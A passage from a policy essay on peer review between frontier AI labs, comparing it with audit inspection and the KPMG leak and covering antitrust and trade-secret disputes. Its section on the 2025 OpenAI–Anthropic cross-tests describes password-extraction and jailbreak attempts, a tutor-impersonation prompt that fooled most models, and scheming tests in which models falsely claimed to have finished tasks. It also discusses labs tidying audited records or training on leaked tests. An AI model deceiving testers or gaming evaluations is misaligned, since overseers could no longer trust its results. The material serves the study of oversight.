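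Reward design and training recipes fall outside the layer. Like AT&T's process, they help determine how good the product is. They may also be easier to steal than a chip-making process. Ham and colleagues explain that chip makers often master individual steps by experiment and find them hard to repeat with different machines or in another factory. An engineer who remembered part of a competitor's process might therefore have had trouble using it. An algorithmic insight can fit in a sentence, and competing frontier labs have the skill to apply it. The labs therefore have at least as much reason as the chip makers to keep such methods from visiting engineers.

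SEMATECH could drop any work that its members would not share, but a safety review has to examine the host's actual tasks and graders, even if there is already agreement on a good method for doing so.

The labs could still divide the work along the lines of SEMATECH's arrangement with Hewlett-Packard. They could build a small training pipeline that no lab uses for a product and plant faults in its graders. Seconded engineers could practise finding the faults and write down a method that works. Neutral staff would then apply the method to the real graders at each lab. The engineers would contribute their current knowledge of training without seeing a competitor's pipeline. However, planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the neutral staff would need enough expertise to notice when the method was failing.

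Relying on common methods also carries a risk. *Collaborative R&D*, an essay on research consortia in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warns that an industry with a single vision of its technology's future may overlook promising alternatives, especially while the technology is young. Methods for testing AI models are still young. If every lab relied on the same test, they could all miss the same fault, so each lab would be wise to keep developing some tests of its own.

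## Auditing's move from rival-firm review to permanent inspectors

Auditors check companies' accounts for the benefit of investors. From 1977 to 2002, American audit firms reviewed one another under a voluntary system that their profession ran. Congress then gave the job of inspecting listed companies' auditors to a body with permanent staff. Review by rivals and inspection by neutral staff each had a notable failure.

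### One firm reviewing another

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main accounting body, set up a section in 1977 for firms with clients overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock-market regulator. About 1,200 firms belonged to it by 2002, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Annual Report* (2002). Every three years, each member had accountants from another firm assess its quality-control system and test whether staff followed it, partly by reading the files of selected audits. A firm usually chose its own reviewer, though a committee could appoint a team instead. The reviewer's report and letter of comments went into a public file, but the working papers stayed private.

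Under rival-firm review, auditors saw a competitor's files, but the main complaint was that reviewers were too lenient. Leaks probably mattered less because auditors all work to the same published standards, so an audit firm's files contain fewer methods worth stealing than a frontier lab's.

The complaint became hard to ignore after Enron, an energy trader, collapsed in late 2001. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had recently had what it called the most extensive peer review in its history, CNN Money (2002) reported. Deloitte, the reviewer, expressed no reservations, so Andersen's managing partner received a letter of congratulation in December, when Enron's collapse was being widely reported. Ernst & Young received a similar letter that month after a review by KPMG, according to Accounting Today's *Peer review*, which asked how reviewers could overlook such well-publicised audit failures.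 Robert Kueppers, a Deloitte partner, later recalled in the SEC Historical Society interview *Robert J. Kueppers* (2020) that he was on the "hot seat" about signing off on Andersen's audit quality as the scandal unfolded.

Some of the weaknesses were known before Enron. An expert panel studied the system at the SEC's request and reported in 2000 that it had too few public representatives and that its discipline seemed slow and ineffective. The panel wanted reviewers to treat the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the system, as their client, but the AICPA refused, according to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002). A reviewer whose client is the firm under review has a reason to keep that firm happy. With only five very large firms, a harsh reviewer could also expect one of the other four to review it before long.

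The Public Oversight Board was poorly placed to correct for this. Its charter capped its budget at $5.2 million, and the system could not subpoena records or witnesses. The members of the committees that ran the reviews were all accountants who belonged to the AICPA.

The profession defended peer review by arguing that peers understand the work and help each other improve. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, wrote in 2005 that firms had benefited from having colleagues assess them, and that better practice mattered as much as protecting the public. Andersen's clean report suggests that investors could learn little from such reports, though it does not prove that Deloitte was lenient, since a review of a firm's general procedures cannot guarantee every audit.

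Peer review continues for firms that do not audit SEC-regulated companies. More than 28,000 firms take part, and at least 52 licensing jurisdictions require it, according to *Peer review a pillar of protecting public interest*, an article from Maryland's association of accountants (MACPA). States can add their own supervision. The New York State Education Department (2026) reports that a New York committee monitors reviews in the state and that it referred significantly more cases to the state's disciplinary office in 2025, after a rule change.

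### The permanent inspectorate

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the audits of listed companies under the SEC's supervision. Its inspectors are its own employees. It had 864 staff in December 2025, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, and most of them work on inspections. The PCAOB visits firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years. It uses a confidential method to choose which audits to examine and tells the firm its choices only later.

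The PCAOB's *Ethics Code* keeps practising auditors off inspection teams by restricting outside work. Board members may not hold another paid job, and staff need permission to hold one. Nobody at the PCAOB may have a financial interest in an audit firm, although board members may draw a fixed pension from one. During their first 12 months, board members and professional staff must stay out of decisions likely to have a material effect on an employer they left in the previous five years.

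The rules for people who leave are looser. Professional staff who negotiate a job with an audit firm must disclose the talks and withdraw from matters that directly affect that firm. For a year after leaving, they may not represent anyone before the PCAOB, or before the SEC on the PCAOB's business, and they may never do so on a specific case they worked on. Their duty of secrecy has no time limit. But the code lets an inspector join an audit firm immediately, and auditing a company does not count as representing it.

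The public part of an inspection report describes audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence to support its opinion, while criticisms of the firm's quality controls go into a confidential part. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to object. George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, explains this process in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

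Kramer is more concerned that permanent inspectors may have become lenient too. At the four biggest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28% to 5% in 2025. Kramer suspects that the PCAOB's board or the SEC removed findings after firms objected, though he admits he is speculating about a secret process. He also notes that the PCAOB's chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at Ernst & Young, and he wants confirmation that they took no part in decisions about it. The firms may simply have improved. But the SEC had recently replaced four of the PCAOB's five board members, as Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* describes, so inspectors who are independent of the firms can still come under pressure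 from the officials who oversee them.

### How KPMG obtained the inspection plans

In 2013 the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected (46%), and the next year the rate rose to 54%. KPMG responded in part by hiring Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had helped inspect the firm. His pay rose from about $240,000 to $525,000, according to *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

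On his last day at the PCAOB, in April 2015, Sweet copied his files to a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect that year, the focus of each inspection and the criteria for choosing them. These details come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), whose facts KPMG admitted.

Partners took Sweet to lunch on his first day and asked about the inspection plans. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's national office, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he had asked Sweet to share only what he was allowed to. Within days Thomas Whittle, Sweet's immediate boss, had the list and forwarded it to Middendorf.

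KPMG had already locked the files for all but two audits on the 2015 list, so Sweet helped audit teams prepare for the inspectors' questions instead. He also gave the selection criteria to a consultant who was trying to predict the next year's inspections.

Meanwhile, Sweet was urging KPMG to hire his friend Cynthia Holder, who still led inspections at the PCAOB. She sent him a confidential document less than two weeks after he arrived at KPMG. Sweet testified that she also asked him whether to report a possible problem in a KPMG audit, and that she agreed not to after he advised against it. KPMG hired her that August.

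A third inspector, Jeffrey Wada, leaked the 2016 plans. He was by then inspecting another firm but could still open the KPMG team's schedule. In March 2016, soon after the PCAOB had passed him over for promotion, he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients. KPMG had already issued its opinions on those companies' accounts but was still within the 45 days the rules allowed for assembling the final files. Sweet, Holder and others went through the files of seven banks and proposed changes, while another partner, David Britt, told the audit teams that the work was routine.

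In its 2016 inspections, the PCAOB then did not criticize how KPMG had audited banks' general allowances for bad loans, a long-standing weakness. Inspectors thought two of the audits so good that they wanted to learn what had gone right. After the leak was discovered, the PCAOB inspected ten other banks and found deficiencies in the same area at six of them. The contrast gives a rough idea of how much the list had helped. An AI lab that knew which training runs a review team would sample could tidy up those records in the same way.

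In January 2017 Wada gave Holder a preliminary list for that year and emailed her his résumé, explaining that he was trying to "sell" himself to KPMG. The final list of 47 audits followed in February. This time the audits were still under way, so KPMG could have changed much more. But Sweet warned a KPMG partner that her audit was on the list. The partner suspected that the firm had confidential information, and her concerns reached KPMG's management, who told the PCAOB. Her objection ended almost two years of leaks that had benefited her own firm.

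Most of the leaked material was the PCAOB's own, but some concerned a competitor. In April 2016, while a KPMG partner was preparing a bid to audit a Spanish bank, Sweet sent the partner the PCAOB's confidential criticisms of another firm's audit of a different Spanish bank. A neutral review body for AI would face the same danger on a larger scale, because it would hold the secrets of every lab it had inspected. A long-serving inspector could take several labs' secrets to a new employer, whereas a seconded reviewer who had visited one host could pass on only that host's secrets.

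### The fine and the overturned convictions

KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and hire an independent consultant, as the SEC announced in *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The penalty also covered widespread cheating on KPMG's internal training exams, so the full amount can't be attributed to the leak of PCAOB data.

Federal prosecutors charged six people. Sweet, Whittle, Holder and Britt pleaded guilty, and Middendorf and Wada stood trial. In March 2019 a jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud and of conspiring to commit it. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

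None of the six convictions survived. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property, and the defence had argued from the start that a list of planned inspections was neither. In December 2022, the federal appeals court in New York ruled in a separate case, *United States v. Blaszczak*, that a health agency's confidential plans for new regulations were not property. The inspection lists had value only for the exercise of regulatory power, and in July 2023 the prosecutors conceded, in a filing catalogued as the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, that they had not shown the lists to be any different from the health agency's plans.

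The appeals court sent the case back for dismissal on 5 December 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). By March 2024 the trial court had also thrown out the convictions of the four who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had already served eight months in prison by then.

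The SEC's case against KPMG was based on a rule requiring auditors to act with integrity, so it did not depend on whether the lists were property. The PCAOB also fined KPMG's former head of audit, Scott Marcello, $100,000 for failing to supervise his staff, according to Compliance Week's *All Jeffrey Wada articles*.

An AI review body could not count on criminal law to protect its inspection plans either, at least if courts saw them as regulatory information. A host lab's training method is easier to describe as property because it has commercial value. The lab could also sue under trade-secret law.

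### Controls on job moves, and their cost

Unlike seconded reviewers, permanent inspectors do not return to a rival after each review. But many eventually want a job in the industry, and the people they inspect are often best placed to offer one. Using LinkedIn profiles from November 2019, POGO found more than 340 PCAOB employees who had worked for one of the four biggest audit firms, out of a budgeted staff of 838. More than 160 people had gone the other way. Among current employees who had moved directly in either direction, half did so within two months. The profiles are an incomplete record, but they show such moves were common.

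Tighter access is the control with the fewest drawbacks. The PCAOB could have kept Wada out of the KPMG schedule once he was inspecting another firm, and blocked Sweet from copying files to his own drive. Neither measure would make inspectors harder to recruit, although strict separation between inspection teams would stop inspectors from learning from colleagues' work at other firms. Tighter access also would not have stopped Holder from passing on what she knew from her own inspections.

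Requiring inspectors to disclose job negotiations also takes little effort, but it depends on the honesty of the person looking for work. The duty also begins late, since under the PCAOB's code, sending a résumé to several employers does not by itself count as negotiating. Once an inspector discloses an approach, their current employer can cut off new information but cannot take back what the inspector already remembers.

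A cooling-off period lets those memories go out of date. Whittle told Sweet that he was most valuable on his first day at KPMG and would become less so as the PCAOB changed its staff and priorities. In 2017, after the leak, the PCAOB barred senior staff for one year from seeking jobs at the firms they inspected, according to *PCAOB imposes one-year revolving door ban after alleged KPMG leak* (Haggerty, 2018). By January 2018, a new chairman was already reviewing the ban.

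An algorithmic insight could also lose much of its value during a one-year cooling-off period, because a typical gain in training efficiency puts a lab only a couple of months ahead. A method that no competitor had found by the end of the year would still be worth stealing. A cooling-off period also does not stop a serving inspector who, like Wada, leaks in the hope of a job.

Employers can refuse to hire their own inspectors. KPMG told POGO that it no longer recruits directly from its regulators or directly hires anyone who has worked on KPMG matters for a regulator. Frontier labs could make the same promise about their reviewers, and a review body could make it a condition of membership. This would reduce an inspector's incentive to please the host lab, but a rival that had not made the promise could still hire the inspector.

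These restrictions make the job less attractive. If the review body pays inspectors while they wait, one who works for four years and then sits out a fifth on full salary costs 25% more per year worked. If it does not pay them, good candidates may stay away, especially engineers who fear that a year outside a frontier lab would leave them behind. The PCAOB now has less money to compensate for this, because the SEC cut its recruitment and relocation funds and its senior pay. The PCAOB expected to end 2026 with 817 staff. Its 2027 budget, which still needs the SEC's approval, is $350 million, according to Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*.

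Expertise is harder to maintain. The PCAOB keeps up with current practice largely by hiring from the firms it inspects, and people are more willing to join if they can go back. A body that made returning difficult would rely more on long-serving staff, whose knowledge of the work would go out of date, as Sweet's knowledge of the PCAOB did. Auditing standards change slowly, so an inspector can remain useful for years. An AI reviewer who last worked on a training run two years ago might not recognise the methods in use, let alone notice a fault in them.

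## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on models the other had already released, without sending staff to the other's offices. Both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first major one of its kind between labs.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API, which lets customers' software send text to a model and receive its answers. Both companies relaxed some "model-external" safeguards, which are protections around a model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. With every filter in place, the tests would partly have measured the filters instead of the models.

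Both companies have long since replaced these models, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 a few weeks before the findings came out. The results are still useful as a record of what one lab can learn about another's model from outside.

### What the tests found

OpenAI first checked whether Claude would follow the instructions of the business deploying it when a user tried to override them. In one test, OpenAI put a password in those instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. On a harder version, Claude did as well as OpenAI's best models or slightly better. It still made some odd mistakes. Opus 4 once recognised the trick and explained that it would not fall for it, but quoted the password in its explanation.

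OpenAI then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its own rules. It disguised each of 60 requests that its policies prohibit in about 20 ways, for example by translating it into another language. Claude scored slightly lower than o3 and o4-mini, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automated grader. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked Claude down for subtler ones. When a landlord who wanted to keep out babies and disabled people asked what to tell applicants, Opus 4 listed lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure. A lab that relies on its own grader could easily misjudge a rival's model. Claude's one real weakness was that it sometimes answered a harmful question if the user asked how people had done such things in the past.

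With web search switched off, Claude refused to answer factual questions as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 refused much less often. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more information.

The last group of tests, which OpenAI had designed with Apollo Research, looked for scheming using 13 simulated tasks that tempted a model to deceive someone. In one, testers gave the model an impossible programming job to see whether it would claim to have finished. OpenAI ran each task 100 times per model and averaged the rates of deception. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, while o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. However, OpenAI had developed nearly all the tasks to catch deception in its own smaller reasoning models, so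 the tests may have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude.

Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated situations involving misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. The o3 model was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, and that it also valued tests in areas it had not emphasised, such as whistleblowing.

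### What neither company saw

The testers worked from the models' answers and some of the reasoning the models wrote before answering. Neither company saw the other's training data, reward design, code or weights, and neither inspected the other's internal security.

Like any test of a released model, this exercise taught the testers how the model behaves but very little about how its developer trained it. A rival could question a model for months without discovering that the developer had trained only every other layer for the first half of the run, as in the invented example earlier.

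The models' answers have some value because a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate them, which is known as distillation. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, points out that anyone testing a model through an API can collect the answers needed for this. But OpenAI's disguised requests and scheming tasks produced only about 2,500 conversations with each model (60 × 20 + 13 × 100), which is a tiny amount of training data, and any customer could have bought more. The tester's only real advantage over a customer was being able to see how the model behaved with some of its safeguards relaxed.

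The testers had so little access that they often could not explain what they found. OpenAI noticed that Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without it. Anthropic's training might have accidentally rewarded deceptive reasoning, or these particular tasks might have prompted unusually bad behaviour. A reviewer with access to the graders and several checkpoints could investigate, but a tester with an API account can only run more tests. OpenAI also judged that the Claude models, which often refused to answer, seemed to prioritise certainty, but it could not see whether Anthropic's training had penalised wrong answers more heavily than missing ones.

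Testing a released model cannot show whether its developer withheld bad results, whether an unreleased model has misbehaved inside the company, or whether an employee could copy the weights. Answering these questions requires people with deeper access, such as the METR staff who worked inside Anthropic in 2026.

### How a tester can lose its own secrets

Cross-testing can also leak information from the tester to the lab whose model is being tested. OpenAI had to send its test prompts to a service that Anthropic controlled, so Anthropic could have read them unless the companies had agreed otherwise. A lab that knows a rival's private tests can train its next model to pass them. It may also do so by accident if the questions end up in its training data. The model's score would then rise whether or not the model had become safer, much as KPMG's inspection results improved after it obtained the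 list of audits.

OpenAI also revealed some of its tests when it published the findings. One test told the model to act as a maths tutor who helps students without giving them the answer. OpenAI published seven prompts that every model resisted and several that most models did not. The most effective prompt, in which the user calmly claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the model's teaching, fooled all but one model. Any lab can now train its models to resist that prompt.

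A tester can limit the damage by withholding most of its questions and writing new ones for each round. It can also generate tests automatically. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes Petri, an openly released tool that uses AI agents to create test situations for other models. Knowing how such a tool works should help the tested lab less than having a copy of the questions, provided the tool keeps creating new situations.

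The 2025 exercise focused on how models were inclined to behave. Tests of dangerous capabilities would risk exposing more of the tester's own techniques.

### The abandoned second round

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that talks earlier that year had brought the two companies close to testing each other's models again. A Chinese news brief, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, summarises the proposed terms. The legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones. Each company would also have promised not to keep the other's data, which might have protected the tester's prompts as well as the host's answers.

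According to second-hand coverage that Ehsan cites, the talks reached the contract stage before the companies abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Neither company appears to have published a second round of tests.

Fear of losing training methods probably does not fully explain why the talks ended, since the terms would have exposed so few of them. Ehsan suggests that liability may discourage labs too. If a lab released a model after a rival had warned it in writing of a danger, anyone harmed could use the warning in court. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both labs, has said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". A lab can avoid creating such evidence by not taking part in cross-testing. This could plausibly make lawyers hesitate, but nobody has shown that it ended these talks.

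### Musk's proposal for review before release

Musk nevertheless proposed, in an interview The Economist published on 23 July 2026, that rivals review one another's most advanced models before release. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk wanted the leading companies to hold a call about safety and security every few weeks and to give competitors a week or two of early access to new models. The government would act only if a company failed to address a flagged security problem. Musk doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was ready, and he wanted the system to start immediately. According to the summary published with the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also endorsed an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a partly private, partly public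 regulator.

Early access would go further than existing cooperation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, but they do not share unreleased models there. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is not a member.

The proposal leaves out most of what a lab's lawyers would want to know. Musk did not specify which companies would take part, whether reviewers would get more than API access, or what they could keep afterwards. It is also unclear who would decide that a problem was serious and whether the developer would have to delay the release while fixing it.

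These details matter because a rival reviewing a model might exaggerate a problem to delay its launch, or use the early access to prepare a response. Musk said in the interview that Anthropic was leading the field, so his company would stand to gain from seeing Anthropic's models early. A week or two is a short time for a thorough review, and early access to a finished model would not show reviewers how the lab trained it.

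### What competitors may tell each other

Antitrust law would limit what two labs could share even if they trusted each other with their secrets. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. Agreeing on prices is almost always illegal, while courts weigh the benefits and harms of many other kinds of cooperation. Exchanging information can also break the law if it helps companies coordinate.

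Prices, product plans and release dates are among the riskiest things for labs to discuss. If two labs tell each other during a safety review when they will release their next models and what they will charge, each knows it won't face a new model from the other before then, so neither has much reason to hurry or cut its price. Their customers could wait longer and pay more, even though the labs never explicitly agreed on anything.

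Agreements to slow down are also risky, because they delay products that customers want. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

Companies can more easily defend sharing test methods, accident reports or warnings that a certain kind of prompt defeats a released model's safeguards. This information helps a competitor make a safer product and need not include prices or launch dates. In the 2025 exercise, the companies also published their results, so customers could read them.

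Unreleased models are harder to deal with. Their test scores show how strong a rival's next product will be, and early access of the kind Musk wants would reveal roughly when it will come out. If reviewers could block a release, competitors would jointly decide when a product reached the market. A host could remove dates and prices from the documents it shows seconded reviewers, but engineers who spend weeks among its staff would probably hear about them anyway. Neutral staff pose less risk because they have no competing product to adjust, as long as they do not pass the information on. Companies can also use clean teams, which keep people who see a rival's data away from competing work.

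A central concern of *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) is that fear of antitrust law can discourage even legal cooperation. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 for guidance on what labs may do together. He recommends that the government consider new legislation modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research, along with clearer guidance from regulators, to create safe harbours, or defined kinds of cooperation that companies can undertake without fear of prosecution. He wants to encourage joint work ranging from cross-testing and incident reports to shared computing power and agreed pauses in development. The antitrust risks differ greatly across that range, so Congress could protect the exchange of test results without protecting a pause.

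A similarly narrow Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reported on the effort to attach an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. In mid-September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) described the chances of any AI proposal passing by the end of the year as slim.

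AI companies have also sought a much broader antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration called this "moat-digging", implying that the companies wanted to protect themselves from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned their sincerity in asking for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

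Labs may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law lets them coordinate more than the debate suggests. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. The 2025 exercise supports this view for released models, because the two companies tested each other's without an exemption. It is a weaker precedent for a review inside a rival lab, where engineers would see unreleased models and might learn when the host planned to sell them.

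## Trade-secret law when researchers change labs, and xAI's suit against OpenAI

If a seconded reviewer took a host's training method back to their own lab, the host could sue. xAI brought this kind of lawsuit against OpenAI after several of its employees moved there in 2025. It alleged that two of them had copied its source code, but a judge dismissed the case twice. A host that suspected a reviewer only of remembering a method would have less evidence.

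### The engineers who left xAI

xAI first sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, on 28 August 2025. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li worked on every part of the technology behind Grok, its main AI model. xAI alleges that on 25 July he copied confidential material from his work laptop to storage of his own. To hide this, it says, he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and he also deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says Li admitted the theft in a handwritten document and again in meetings, with his lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing, Konduparty (2026) reports.

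At a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a restraining order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The order kept Li out of OpenAI until xAI could confirm that he no longer had any of its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. The FBI had already searched his home and seized his phones, computers and notebooks.

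In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of luring staff away to get xAI's secrets. Eight people had left for OpenAI around the same time. One of them, the engineer Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly sent source code from his work laptop to a personal device. He and Li had both been talking to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

OpenAI replied that it "does not need or want" anyone's trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Musk’s xAI Filed Secrets Suit to ‘Bully’ Ex-Workers* (2025). OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) pointed out that Li had never worked for OpenAI. xAI had emphasized a "cloud storage" link that the recruiter sent him, but OpenAI said it led only to hiring paperwork. By xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code while he was on garden leave, when xAI still employed him but kept him away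 from work. He did not start at OpenAI until 2 September.

### What a claimant has to prove

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a claimant must identify a trade secret and show that it took reasonable steps to protect the secret and that the defendant misappropriated it.

Courts increasingly expect a claimant to describe the secret precisely. A host that accused a rival of learning how it trains models would have to name the method and show that competitors could not easily have worked it out, which is difficult because several labs often pursue the same idea. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million jury verdict because the trial judge had wrongly required the defendant to prove that the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

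Reasonable protection is easier to show. xAI listed background checks, security training, encrypted devices and a confidentiality agreement that every employee signs. The agreement requires departing staff to return or delete all confidential material and to let xAI check their personal systems. A host that admitted reviewers on similar terms would probably satisfy this part of the test.

xAI's case failed on misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent. If the defendant got the secret from someone other than its owner, the claimant must also show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, that the source had obtained it improperly or was breaking a duty of confidence.

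### The rulings and the appeal

On 24 February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit but let xAI amend it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). According to heise online's *No plausible claim*, she accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of its former employees, but OpenAI was the only defendant. xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files or made a job offer conditional on them. Beck Reed Riden note that xAI's earlier restraining order against Li kept him out of OpenAI, so xAI could not argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge.

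xAI tried again in March, adding allegations about how OpenAI had questioned Li on his past work. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. She considered such questions a routine part of hiring and warned that a different ruling could make employers liable whenever they asked candidates about earlier jobs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). At most, she found, xAI had described the passive receipt of information, which is not misappropriation under the Act, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

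xAI appealed on 13 July. In its opening brief, filed on 24 August, it argued that Lin had set "an impossibly high bar" and given bad actors a way to escape liability, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December. Lin decided the case before xAI could demand OpenAI's internal documents, so her rulings do not establish whether anyone at OpenAI ever used xAI's methods.

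OpenAI also asked Lin to order xAI to pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees, saying that xAI had sued in bad faith to discourage staff from leaving, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). Such awards are rare, and most courts require both a claim with no reasonable basis and an improper motive. Still, a host with only a suspicion would have to consider the risk of paying the other side's fees before suing.

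### Copied files and remembered ideas

Copying files leaves traces, so xAI could give the dates on which its engineers allegedly took them and the devices they used. In July 2026 Apple accused OpenAI and two former Apple employees of taking secrets to speed up OpenAI's work on consumer devices, according to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*. By October OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed material and to collect forensic images, or complete copies, of 14 employees' devices, as Levytam (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. OpenAI then alleged that one of its former employees had taken files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. The court has not decided whether either company is right. Both have files and devices for their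 experts to examine, but a forensic image cannot show what an engineer remembers.

A claimant can sometimes prove use from the resulting product instead. In a 2019 case that Beck Reed Riden describe, the self-driving company WeRide accused its former chief executive of taking its code to a new competitor. The competitor was demonstrating advanced driving features ten weeks after an engineer left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. The competitor had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most other companies put it elsewhere. The judge found this evidence strong enough for a preliminary injunction. In another case, a software company's product had the same odd bugs as its rival's.

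A training method seldom leaves such visible signs. If a home lab cut the cost of its next training run by 20%, outsiders might never find out. If they did, the lab could say that its own researchers had found the saving, and that might well be true. AI companies release more capable models so often that a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft.

The dispute over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, shows how hard it is to trace an idea. OpenAI published the solution, which its AI agents had found, on 8 September 2026. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, Live Science reported that month. OpenAI denies seeing that work, and *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that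 the company denies any ties to other research. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

An outsider has little evidence for choosing between these accounts. OpenAI's records could show when its agents first tried the method, but they might not include a remark that prompted someone to suggest it. The speed of the work does not help either. WeRide's expert could argue that ten weeks was impossibly short, but OpenAI's system of about 10,000 agents took 88 hours. As AI does more of the labs' research, courts will find it harder to infer copying from fast progress.

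### Inevitable disclosure

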